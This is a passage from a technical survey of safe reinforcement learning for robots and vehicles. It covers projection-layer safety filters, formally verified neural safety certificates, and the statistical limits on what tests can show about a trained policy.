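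The second phase trains the policy for the task. The policy's last layer is a projection, which replaces the network's proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies a list of CBF inequalities. The list has one inequality for the safety margin at each of several moments along the backup trajectory, and another for the base set at its end. To construct these inequalities, the layer simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how a small change in that state would alter the rest of the trajectory. The action taken now affects all later states, so relative degree is no longer a problem. Each inequality is linear in the action, and the backup policy's action always satisfies them all, so the layer can always find an allowed action.

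The projection is also differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. The task policy can therefore learn with the layer in place. Yun and colleagues prove that if the network can approximate every policy in a given class, then with the layer added it can still approximate every policy in that class that satisfies the inequalities.

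### Why poor training doesn't break the guarantee

The guarantee does not require either network to be accurate. The layer corrects whatever the task network proposes. The backup network determines the size of the safe set, but because the layer simulates that same network at every step to check where the backup policy leads, a training error can only exclude safe states from the set. An error in a learned reachability value, by contrast, can label a state as safe when a violation is already unavoidable.

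PS2-RL's guarantee assumes known, deterministic dynamics in which the action enters linearly. If a gust of wind pushes the drone off the simulated trajectory, the proof no longer applies. The system must also start in the implied set, because the layer may have no allowed action when the system is outside that set. The policy must also act often enough. At 4.5 m/s, the drone travels 9 centimetres during the 0.02 seconds that it holds each action. The inequalities apply only at sampled moments along the backup trajectory, so the proof also needs a limit on how fast things can change between those moments.

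### Tests on a unicycle and a quadrotor

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks in which following the target path exactly would break the safety rule. In one, a unicycle with three state dimensions was given a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to either side, but had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state dimensions had to fly a vertical loop and flip over at the top. The loop reached 3.5 metres, but the quadrotor had to stay below a ceiling at 3 metres.

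They trained each method ten times and ran every trained policy 1,000 times. The table gives the share of runs without a violation and the typical distance from the target path, averaged over the middle half of the ten policies. Several methods build on soft actor-critic (SAC).

| Method | How it handles safety | Safe runs, unicycle | Sideways error | Safe runs, quadrotor | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
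| SAC, low penalty | Subtracts 1 per unsafe step | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | Subtracts 1,000 per unsafe step | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Expected-cost limit of zero | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | Expected-cost limit of zero | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL | CBF filter and reward penalty | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
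| MPS | Accepts an action or switches to recovery | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | Projection layer | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | Projection layer | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

PS2-RL with the learned backup followed the path more closely than any other method that was safe in every run. But the unicycle's speed error was larger than with the hand-designed backup (0.80 against 0.43 m/s), because the reward gave more weight to its sideways position.

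SAC-Lagrangian and CPO varied widely between training runs, which their averages don't show. On both tasks, each method produced at least one policy that failed in all 1,000 of its runs, even though the cost limit was zero. A high penalty worked much better. Its largest violation on the quadrotor was 4 millimetres, and it followed the loop more closely than PS2-RL with the hand-designed backup. But the method doesn't rule out a worse violation in another run.

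MPS broke the lane limit in 2.2% of the unicycle's runs, once by 0.67 metres. Yun and colleagues attribute these violations to chattering, in which the shield switches rapidly back and forth at the edge of the set. CBF-RL flew the loop poorly because its filter could adjust only the thrust, and a drone in the middle of a flip also needs to turn. The filter's inequality did not contain the rotation, which affects the height less directly than the thrust does.

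The perfect safety record adds less to the proof than it seems. The simulator used the same dynamics as the projection layer, so the runs could have exposed a programming mistake but not an error in the dynamics model. Yun and colleagues also used only starting states from which the backup policy could recover, and they varied the quadrotor's starting position by only 0.1 metres in each direction. They leave uncertain dynamics, perception and tests on real hardware to future work.

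### How cautious the filter has to be

A safe filter can still make the policy perform its task badly. For the car, the states with d ≥ 0 and a speed of at most 1 form a controlled invariant set. A filter built on that set would limit the car to a speed of 1 even a kilometre from the wall.

PS2-RL reduces this caution by improving the backup policy. On the unicycle task, the hand-designed backup could return to the base set within one second from 23% of the states tested, and the learned one from 33%. With a separately trained backup and a three-second horizon, the implied set covered 98.18% of the viability kernel that the researchers computed on a grid. They made that comparison only at 5 m/s.

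The kernel of the ten-dimensional quadrotor can't be computed on a grid, so the researchers sampled states that matter for the loop. The learned backup recovered from 84% of them, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. Some of the remaining states may be unrecoverable under any policy, but the test doesn't measure how many.

A longer horizon enlarges the set but adds inequalities. The layer had to satisfy 110 of them for the quadrotor, and adding a wall on each side raised the number to 312. All 10,000 runs were still safe, but the position error grew to 0.74 metres. Training the task policy took 12.8% longer, and each decision took 31.9% longer.

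On one graphics processor, training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the unicycle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor with only the ceiling. Training the task policy took about 4 and 13 hours, respectively. Once trained, the quadrotor's policy took 0.62 milliseconds per decision, well within the 20 milliseconds between actions.

The most computationally intensive part of the simulation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so going from 10 to 40 dimensions would multiply its computation by 64. A grid would grow far more. These tests don't show whether a backup policy for 40 dimensions would recover from enough states.

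### Removing the layer, or adding it late

Yun and colleagues also switched off the projection layer in their best quadrotor policy after training. The drone exceeded the ceiling in all 1,000 runs, by about half a metre on average. The network had learned to fly well with the layer correcting it, but not to stay below the ceiling by itself, so copying it to a robot without the layer removes all of the protection.

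They then did the reverse, adding the layer to a policy trained without any safety mechanism. This policy was safe in every run but followed the loop less well than one trained with the layer from the start, whose errors in position, speed and orientation were 41–45% smaller. A policy trained without the layer learns manoeuvres that the layer blocks, and each correction leaves it in a different state from the one its action was meant to reach. This may also partly explain why the filter in the JointSAC comparison earned less reward on most tasks.

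### When many proposals become one action

A projection can make training difficult because it can turn different unsafe proposals into the same action. Suppose the filter requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and the best action is to brake at 4. If the network's output is to brake at 2, hold speed or accelerate, the car brakes at 2.5 each time and earns the same reward. These rewards don't show that braking harder would be better, or which proposal was closest to being safe.

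Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare how it affects two ways of training. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the training algorithm uses only the policy's proposed actions and their results. The second, used in PS2-RL, makes the filter the policy's last layer, and the training algorithm computes gradients through it.

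If the filter is part of the environment, the network that estimates each proposal's value should learn to give the same value to all proposals that the filter corrects to the same action. Its slope in the direction of the correction is then zero, so the policy gets no gradient back towards the safe actions. An inaccurate value network can help here, because its errors may leave some slope. If the filter is a layer of the policy, the gradient through the projection is exactly zero in the direction of the correction, however accurate the value network is. At a corner where several constraints meet, the gradient is zero in several directions.

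Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same optimal value, so in principle the choice between them doesn't matter. They also prove that, with random policies, algorithms that learn only the value of states and not of actions make identical updates under either approach. With deterministic policies, however, their experiments confirmed that aliasing does more harm when the filter is a layer.

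The usual remedy is to penalise the size of the correction. If a is the proposal and a_safe the action after projection, the reward falls by

w‖a − a_safe‖²,

where w is a weight the engineer chooses. Proposals far outside the safe set now score worse than those just outside, which restores the missing slope. A policy that already proposes safe actions pays nothing. However, if the policy adds random noise to explore, the noise sometimes crosses the boundary, so a large w can push the policy further from the edge than safety requires.

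A penalty in the reward can't fix the gradient through a layer, so engineers add a term to the policy's training objective. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second value network to predict future corrections and so imitate the effect of the reward penalty. With such remedies, training through the layer matched or outperformed the improved version of the other approach on a range of tasks. The choice of remedy therefore matters more than where the engineer places the filter.

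### Shaping the network near the boundary

A projection layer solves an optimisation problem at every step. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) avoids this by constraining the network itself, so the trained policy runs like any other network.

One method handles a failure set with one flat boundary, such as a wall, by using a strip of safe states in front of it as a buffer. Every trajectory has to cross the buffer before it can fail. If the policy pushes the system away from the boundary everywhere in the buffer, no trajectory reaches the failure set.

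An ordinary network could behave differently at each of the infinitely many points in the buffer. Networks with common activation functions such as ReLU are piecewise linear, and an existing algorithm called POLICE adjusts each layer so that a chosen region falls within a single linear piece. When that region is the buffer, the policy inside it has the form a = Ds + e, with a fixed matrix D and vector e.

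This means that checking the corners of the buffer is enough. Suppose a linear model predicts the rate of change of the safety margin to within ε everywhere in the buffer. If the true margin grows at a rate of at least 2ε at every corner, the model predicts at least ε there. Under a linear policy, the prediction at any point inside the buffer is a weighted average of the predictions at the corners, so it is also at least ε. The true rate is at most ε below the prediction, so the margin never shrinks in the buffer. If the policy acts in steps, the buffer must also be wider than the largest possible step towards the boundary, or the system could jump over the buffer.

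The method needs a simulator or robot to try actions on and an estimate of ε that isn't too low, but it doesn't need the equations of motion. Bouvier and colleagues tested it in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a seven-joint robot arm. On the arm, it satisfied the constraint better and earned more reward than the methods they compared it with.

The theory covers only one flat constraint and deterministic dynamics, though, and in practice the action has to affect the safety margin directly. That excludes the example of the car and the wall, because at d = 0 and v = 4 the car moves towards the wall whatever its driver does, so no policy can satisfy the condition at that corner of the buffer. The number of corners is also a problem in high dimensions. If each state variable has its own upper and lower limit, a buffer in 10 dimensions has 1,024 corners, and one in 30 dimensions has about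 a billion.

This guarantee depends on the outcome of training, unlike that of PS2-RL. POLICE makes the policy linear in the buffer, but the network has to learn to push in the right direction. If the trained policy fails the test at even one corner, the proof doesn't apply.

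## Proving that a neural policy keeps the invariant

A learned value function can classify a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable, and testing can't rule this out for every state. An engineer can rule it out by proving that the trained network, as a mathematical function, meets two conditions throughout a region of the state space. A network proven to meet them is called a certificate. A safety filter that uses it keeps the invariant whatever action the task policy proposes, as long as the model of the system is right.

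The proofs described here cover systems with two to six dimensions, while solvers without proofs, such as the gradient-free method of Feng and colleagues, have handled systems with 80. PS2-RL avoids the limit on proofs by proving in advance only that its small base set is safe, and simulating the backup policy from states outside that set.

### Two conditions on the accepted states

Let π be a fixed backup policy and V a neural network that accepts a state s when V(s) ≥ 0. The conditions are:

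- Constraint satisfaction: every accepted state is outside the failure set. If V(s) ≥ 0, then g(s) ≥ 0.
- Forward invariance: every accepted state leads to an accepted state. If V(s) ≥ 0, then V(f(s, π(s))) ≥ 0.

Suppose a run under π starts in an accepted state. Forward invariance means that if the state at step t is accepted, the state at step t + 1 is too, so by induction every state in the run is accepted. Constraint satisfaction then means that none of them is a failure.

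V doesn't have to equal the reachability value, because the two conditions depend only on which states V accepts. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it almost impossible to prove that a network solves the reachability equation exactly, since a network always has some approximation error.

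For the car and the wall, full braking can serve as the backup policy and V = d − v as a candidate certificate. The candidate satisfies the constraint, because d ≥ v implies d ≥ 0. But forward invariance fails in three states. From d = 4 and d = 5 at v = 4, braking leads to rejected states, and the car then crashes. Braking from d = 3, v = 3 also leads to a rejected state, d = 1, v = 2, but the car stops in time from there, so V is wrong to reject that state.

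A failed check therefore doesn't show that an accepted state is unsafe. Yang and colleagues call the two conditions both necessary and sufficient for a set of safe states, but the set containing only d = 3, v = 3 is safe without being invariant. This matters for training because an engineer can repair a failed certificate either by removing the state that fails the check or by accepting the state that follows it.

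### Searching with integer variables

Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so a program has to reason about infinitely many states instead of checking the car's states one at a time, as it could with whole-number distances and speeds. Wang and colleagues describe one method that checks individual points and uses a Lipschitz bound to cover the gaps between them, but the number of points it needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

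A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver searches the whole region for a counterexample to forward invariance, which is a state s with V(s) ≥ 0 and V(f(s, π(s))) < 0. If the solver proves that no such state exists, forward invariance holds.

The method works for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the solver knows which units are on, the network is a linear function and the search is easy. The program therefore gives each unit a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input x lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, its output y must satisfy

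y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ), y ≤ uδ.

With δ = 1 these inequalities force y = x, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. The solver fixes a few switches at a time and, if the remaining linear problem has no solution, discards every combination that shares those settings.

A network with two layers of 32 units has 64 switches and up to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, linear pieces. The forward invariance check contains two copies of V, one for the present state and one for the next, and may also contain a network for the dynamics. Most combinations of switch settings can't occur, but the solver still has to rule them out.

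Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, note that this kind of verification is NP-hard. It is hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. For an input x between 0 and 1, the sum ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1, so a network can test whether each input is exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true). For such inputs, the rule "x or y or z" holds exactly when ReLU(1 − x − y − z) is 0. A method that could always decide quickly whether some input produces a given output could therefore also decide quickly whether any set of such rules has a solution, which no known algorithm can do. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a particular certificate may still be easy to check.

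### Bounding the network over a box

Another way to check a condition is to calculate bounds on the network over a whole box of states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. To prove that a function F is positive on a box, the verifier replaces each nonlinear step in F with straight-line bounds and combines them into one linear function that never exceeds F on the box. The linear function's minimum on the box is easy to compute, and if it is positive, F is positive on the whole box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and tries again on the smaller boxes, where the straight-line bounds fit more closely.

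For x between −1 and 1, the function F(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − x/2 has a minimum of 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with its lower bound 0 gives 0.1 − x/2, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1, so this bound can't prove that F is never negative. If the verifier splits the interval at 0, ReLU(x) is 0 on the left half and x on the right half, and F is at least 0.1 on both. The verifier can also avoid the split by adjusting the slope of the lower bound. The line x/2 lies below ReLU(x) on the whole interval, and substituting it gives F(x) ≥ 0.1.

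The verifier can prove forward invariance on a box by showing either that V is negative throughout the box, so it contains no accepted states, or that V is non-negative at every next state. Boxes on the edge of the accepted set are the hardest to verify. If the policy steers the system only slightly back from the edge, the verifier needs very small boxes to confirm this.

Bound propagation handles sines and other smooth functions directly, while MILP needs every function in the check to be piecewise linear. Bound propagation can also process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Yang and colleagues still chose MILP because the more advanced verifiers are designed for large image classifiers and can be slower on small networks.

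### Training on the counterexamples

If the check fails, the solver returns a state that breaks a condition. The training algorithm adds this state to its data, adjusts the network and calls the solver again. It repeats this until the solver proves that no such state exists.

A newly trained network usually has many counterexamples, but each solver call finds only one. Yang and colleagues therefore put a cheaper search in between. Their pipeline, Cersyve, has three stages:

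1. Train V on random states with Fisac's discounted recursion, which can leave the accepted set too large.
2. Search for counterexamples by following the network's gradients from many starting states at once, and train on those found.
3. When this search stops finding any, call the MILP solver. If it finds a counterexample, return to the second stage.

Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the accepted set. The algorithm repairs a failure of forward invariance by raising V at the next state relative to V at the present one, but both values can fall in the process. In the extreme case, the network rejects every state, which makes it useless even though it satisfies both conditions, because there is nothing left to check.

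To counter this, Cersyve also looks for rejected states that are outside the failure set and lead into the accepted set in one step. Accepting such a state is safe if the set is already invariant. In the car example, d = 0, v = 1 is one of these states, and once V accepts it, d = 1, v = 2 becomes another. Accepting these two states repairs the failure at d = 3, v = 3. After V also rejects the two states that really lead to a crash, the accepted set equals the viability kernel.

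Yang and colleagues tested Cersyve on nine simulated systems with two to six dimensions, using value networks with two layers of 32 units. They counted a state as safe if the backup policy caused no violation in 100 steps from it, and measured the share of safe states that the certificate accepted. Adding the step that accepts further states raised this share from 1.4% to about 40% for a cart balancing a pole, and from zero to about 40% for a six-dimensional robot arm.

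They also made the networks easier to check by adding a training penalty when neighbouring states switch on different units, which reduces the number of linear pieces. On a three-dimensional unicycle, this cut the final check from 43 minutes to 12 seconds. On a four-dimensional quadrotor, the final check took 3 seconds with the penalty, while training and checking without any such penalty exceeded the two-hour limit.

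With all these techniques, Cersyve produced a certificate for each of the nine systems, and the certificates accepted between 40% and 96% of the safe states. For a robot dog with a neural policy, an earlier, unverified value network had accepted a state from which the policy broke the safety rule. The certified network rejected that state. Yang and colleagues don't guarantee that the loop will succeed on other systems. Even when a useful certificate exists, the search may miss counterexamples that the solver keeps finding, the solver may run out of time, or the accepted set may become empty.

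### Finding whole regions of counterexamples

A gradient search explores only the states near its starting points, so it can find no counterexamples even when some exist elsewhere. Each time this happens, the pipeline starts a slow MILP check that is bound to fail. In October 2026, Clement and colleagues replaced the gradient search with one that covers the whole state space.

Their method labels random states by whether they break either condition and trains a collection of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the space into boxes, and the method keeps the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating. With high confidence, these boxes cover at least a chosen share of all the violating states. The method then draws many states from the boxes, tests each one exactly and trains on the real counterexamples. It estimates the violating regions because listing them exactly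 would be #P-hard (at least as hard as NP-hard). An error in the estimate can slow training but can't invalidate the certificate, because MILP still performs the final check.

Clement and colleagues compared the two searches on four of the Cersyve systems and a small racing car, again using networks with two layers of 32 units. They tuned both methods the same way and averaged the results over three random starts. The table gives the share of safe states certified and the total time.

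| System | Dimensions | Gradient search | Time | Region search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 4 min | 97.4% | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 97 min | 94.6% | 21 min |
| Racing car | 4 | None | Timed out | 61.6% | 29 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 139 min | 45.0% | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 133 min | 69.9% | 29 min |

The region search was faster on every system. It certified clearly more states on the robot arm and produced a certificate for the racing car, where the gradient search reached the 150-minute limit. Results varied widely between runs. For the gradient search on the robot arm, the standard deviation of the time was larger than the average.

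On the cart-pole, the accepted set has curved edges that axis-aligned boxes fit poorly, and both methods left more than half of the safe states uncertified. A filter using either certificate would override the task policy in many states from which the backup policy could keep the system safe.

These percentages also depend on the backup policy, because a state counts as safe only if that policy keeps the system safe. The viability kernel may contain other states that only a better policy could keep safe, so the 97% for the pendulum is not a share of the kernel. Proving invariance for the best possible action instead of a fixed policy is harder, because it adds an optimisation inside the search for counterexamples.

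Clement and colleagues also doubled the layer width to 64 units and tried α,β-CROWN as well as MILP. Both verifiers certified 97% to 98% of the pendulum's safe states. They ran this test only on the two-dimensional pendulum, so it is weak evidence about larger networks in higher dimensions.

### A certified filter on a racing car

An accept-or-replace filter can check each proposed action with V and use π as its backup policy. Every action it carries out then leads to an accepted state, so the earlier induction still applies and the task policy can be any network.

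Clement and colleagues built such a filter for RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale car. Its certificate takes four inputs: the car's sideways distance from the planned path, its heading error, and the free space on its left and right. The backup policy steers towards the middle of the free corridor. They ran five simulations with randomly placed obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds.

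| Controller | Runs with a collision | Steps under filter or backup control |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower without a filter | 5 of 5 | 0% |
| Backup policy alone | 4 of 5 | 100% |
| Path follower with the filter | 0 of 5 | 58% |

With only five runs, the true collision rate with the filter could be as high as 45%. The backup policy collided in four runs, although it was proved never to leave the accepted set. In those runs, the car either started outside the set or didn't behave like the verified model. One likely reason is that the model holds the corridor's width constant, while the free space actually shrinks as the car approaches an obstacle.

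The tested filter also braked if the car was about to leave the accepted set or exceeded its operating limits, and the proof doesn't cover this braking. The five runs without a collision are therefore evidence for the whole system, including the emergency braking, so they can't show how much the certificate contributed.

The researchers then put the same certificate on a physical car and drove it on a previously unseen track. The car stayed close to the planned path when the track was clear and, in another run, passed six obstacles without a collision.

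### When the model is wrong

The theorem for this filter assumes that the car starts in an accepted state and that the network model predicts the next state exactly under the backup policy. Clement and colleagues check the proposed actions with the known equations of motion, but they prove forward invariance on a ReLU network trained to imitate those equations. Yang and colleagues do the same for their nonlinear systems, and treat the model as if it were the real system. A solver's rounding errors also add a small gap.

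If the prediction is never off by more than ε, the proof can allow for the error. Yang and colleagues propose adding an unknown error Δ, bounded by ε, to the predicted state and having the solver search over both s and Δ for a counterexample. If the bound applies to each state variable separately, the search is still an MILP. Clement and colleagues suggest a Lipschitz margin instead. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, the proof only has to show that V is at least Lε at the predicted next state. With L = 2 and ε = 0.05, the required margin is 0.1. Neither team tested its proposal.

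A robust certificate exists only if the backup policy can correct the model's errors. The car can't reverse, so no state is safe forever if its distance from the wall can change by an unpredicted 0.01 at each step, even when it is parked. A lane-keeping policy can tolerate a similar error if it steers back by more than the car drifts.

The engineer also has to justify ε. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) measures the largest model error on a grid of points and adds a margin to its certificate conditions, which concern stability. This requires an assumption about the error between the points. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, prove a bound on the error over the whole region and then treat the error as a bounded disturbance. Their proof compares the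 network with known equations, so it doesn't cover the error between those equations and the physical car. No proof from the equations alone can bound that second error, so the engineer has to bound it using measurements and judgement.

### Bounding the error of a learned value

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, check a learned value function against the equations of motion directly. They train a network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, much as DeepReach does, and then prove how far it can be from the true value. If the network is off by at most ε₁ at the final time T and violates the equation by at most ε₂ everywhere else, its error at time t is at most

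ε = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

Any state with a learned value of at least ε is therefore safe until time T with the best actions, even under the worst allowed disturbance. When the goal is to avoid failure, only overestimates of the value are dangerous, because they mark unsafe states as safe, as *ConDR* (2026) also points out. Subtracting ε from the learned value removes these overestimates.

To prove the two limits, Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a solver for formulas that may contain sines and exponentials. No algorithm can decide all such formulas, so dReal allows a small tolerance. A counterexample it reports may therefore be false, but a result that none exists is a proof.

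Their worked example is a point with a position and a speed, and the network has a single layer of 16 units. The solver certified ε = 0.30 in 23 minutes. At 0.27 it found a counterexample in 22 seconds. After the network was retrained near that counterexample, the solver certified 0.27 in 46 minutes. It then certified the same network at 0.243 in another 92 minutes. At 0.219 it found a new counterexample, and further training could not reduce the error enough.

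The final bound is coarse because the function that defines the starting region in this example only goes down to −0.5 at its centre. The bound also covers only one unit of time. With the first certificate's ε₁ and ε₂, a horizon of 10 units would allow an error of about 2.9. A Cersyve certificate has no time limit because it needs only the right set of accepted states, not accurate values. But it covers one fixed policy without disturbances, while CARe covers disturbances and the best available actions.

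If a full proof would take too long, a program can check part of the certificate while the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks only the states that the system could reach soon from its current state, without needing to know future actions. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, its monitor detected violations of the certificate's conditions with little extra computation. Checking so few states takes far less computation than a proof for the whole region. But it finds a flaw only when the satellite is already close to the states where the certificate fails, so the engineer needs a backup that still works from there.

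## What tests can show about a trained policy

A single failure in a test proves that a policy can violate an invariant, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it never will. Formal proofs so far cover systems with few dimensions, so engineers have to rely on tests for most neural policies. Tests can put an upper limit on how often a policy fails, but that limit holds only for the policy, starting states and disturbances tested.

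### No failures in N runs

If a policy fails with probability p on each run, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. For p = 3/N, this is about 5%. After N runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. *Physical AI* calculates an upper bound of 13.9% after 20 clean runs. After 10,000 clean runs the bound is about 0.03%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

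Even a failure probability of 0.0003 per run can mean many failures. A robot that makes 100 runs a day makes 36,500 a year, and would fail in about 11 of them.

If some runs fail, engineers can use the exact binomial limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. One failure in 10,000 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.0003 to about 0.00047. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance test on this bound for customers who receive a policy without access to its network. The customer accepts the policy only if the upper limit is below a threshold chosen in advance. The paper rejects the usual bell-curve formula because it is unreliable when the failure rate is near zero. With no failures, the formula gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty.

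The bound requires independent runs, so each run needs a newly drawn starting state and new noise. Real robot trials often share a setup or an operator, and simulated ones may share a map. Feng and colleagues' racing car had no collisions in 50 simulated runs, but those runs used only three new tracks. If the track layout determines whether the car crashes, the sample size is 3 rather than 50, and up to 63% of tracks could be dangerous.

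Picking the best of several policies by their test results also invalidates the bound. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 4% of runs, and each gets 100 test runs. There is a 29% chance that at least one policy passes every run, and the 3% limit would be false for that policy. The engineer can test the chosen policy again on new runs, or raise the limit to about 6% to account for the selection.

### Why the next training run may turn out differently

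A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training a network, such as its initial weights. The 3/N bound applies to one finished policy. If the engineer retrains it, even with the same code and settings, the count of clean runs restarts at zero.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained five safety filters that differed only in their random seeds. Each filter supervised a simulated car that had to overtake another vehicle while avoiding oncoming traffic. Over 50 trials per filter, violations occurred in 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6% of trials, compared with 46% without a filter. If all five filters had the same true failure rate, a spread this wide would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments. A low violation rate for one filter therefore may not hold for another trained the same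 way with a different seed.

For a claim about the training method, the sample size is the number of trained policies. If 5 out of 5 are safe, up to 45% of future training runs could still produce an unsafe policy, at 95% confidence. With 10 out of 10 the limit is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 policies, all of them safe. Running each policy 1,000 times instead of 100 doesn't change these limits. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds because their confidence intervals narrowed only slowly after five. But those intervals describe average reward and cost, which can look stable even when one training run in five goes badly wrong.

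On one of Rao and colleagues' cheetah tasks, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 152.87 unsafe steps per run over five trained policies, with a standard deviation of 341.14. One policy seems to account for nearly all of the unsafe steps, since one policy with about 763 per run and four with almost none would produce almost exactly that mean and standard deviation.

Repeating a training run can also give a different result. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared five pairs of reruns on one task, and in four pairs the costs differed more than twofold at some point in training.

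Combining several filters makes the result depend less on the random seed. Tabbara and colleagues let the car follow its normal controller if at least one filter accepted the next state, and otherwise used the backup policy of the filter with the highest safety estimate. The combination had violations in 4% of trials, which was close to the rate for the best single filter and much lower than the rate for the worst.

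### Bounding the unsafe part of a learned set

A learned value function accepts some states as safe, and an engineer may want to know what share of them really are. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, answer this with samples:

1. Fix the set, for example all states with a learned value above some threshold.
2. Draw N independent states from the set, using a chosen probability distribution.
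3. Simulate the learned policy from each state and count the k runs that fail.
4. Find the smallest ε for which the sum, over i from 0 to k, of (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) is at most β.

The sum is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe, weighting states by the distribution from step 2. For k = 0 and β = 0.05, this is the 3/N bound. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶, which takes only about 12 times as many samples as β = 0.05 when no run fails.

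Researchers tested a method on a nine-dimensional system of three cars that had to avoid each other. In one learned set, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. An earlier version of the method could certify only sets with no failures in the sample. Lowering the certified safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the set by about 45%. That trade-off may be acceptable for some purposes, but a set with 731 known failures doesn't support a claim that an invariant holds. The method also assumes that no disturbance acts on the cars.

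The mathematics comes from scenario optimization, which chooses a design's parameters so that it satisfies a constraint in every sampled scenario, apart from a few that the engineer discards. It then bounds the chance that a new scenario violates the constraint. Lin and Bansal optimize a single number, but fitting more parameters to the same samples weakens the guarantee because the design can adapt to those samples. For convex problems, fitting 10 parameters without discarding any sample gives the same bound as 9 failures in a test of a fixed set, which is about 15.7/N instead of 3/N.

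### What conformal prediction adds

Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee by ranking runs. Suppose an engineer records the smallest safety margin in each of N + 1 runs. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their results is equally likely, the last run is worse than all the others with probability at most 1/(N + 1). So before the test begins, the chance that the first N runs are clean and the next one fails is at most 1/(N + 1).

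For 10,000 runs that is about 0.0001, a third of the 3/N limit. It is smaller because it averages over all the test sets the engineer might have drawn, including those that would have revealed a failure. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this averaged guarantee from one that holds, with a stated confidence, for the samples actually drawn. An engineer deciding whether to deploy a particular policy needs the second kind.

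Lin and Bansal also derive the second kind from conformal prediction and get the same formula. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found a mistake in this derivation. Conformal prediction requires the engineer to fix the error rate before seeing the data, but Lin and Bansal, like Tabbara and colleagues, calculate it from the number of failures they observed. The binomial bound can use the observed count, so the formula still holds for a set fixed in advance. A corrected conformal argument gives a slightly weaker limit. In an experiment with 1,500 samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the limits were 2.26% for the binomial bound and 2.80% for the conformal one.

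Conformal prediction is more useful for adjusting a set than for testing it. Tabbara and colleagues measured how far each filter's value function overestimated safety on 10,000 sampled states. They then subtracted from the function a correction large enough to cover most of the errors, so that the filter would intervene earlier.

### When the system visits other states

These guarantees depend on where the samples come from. If the deployed system visits no group of states more than M times as often as the test did, its failure rate is at most M times the limit. Suppose 0.01% of a set is unsafe, all of it near the edge. A policy that drives fast to earn reward may visit the edge 100 times as often as a uniform sample would, which would raise the failure rate to 1%. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the samples, but only if they know the ratio between the deployment and test distributions.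 *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set can cover most of the reachable states in a sample and still miss a separate region that the system seldom visits.

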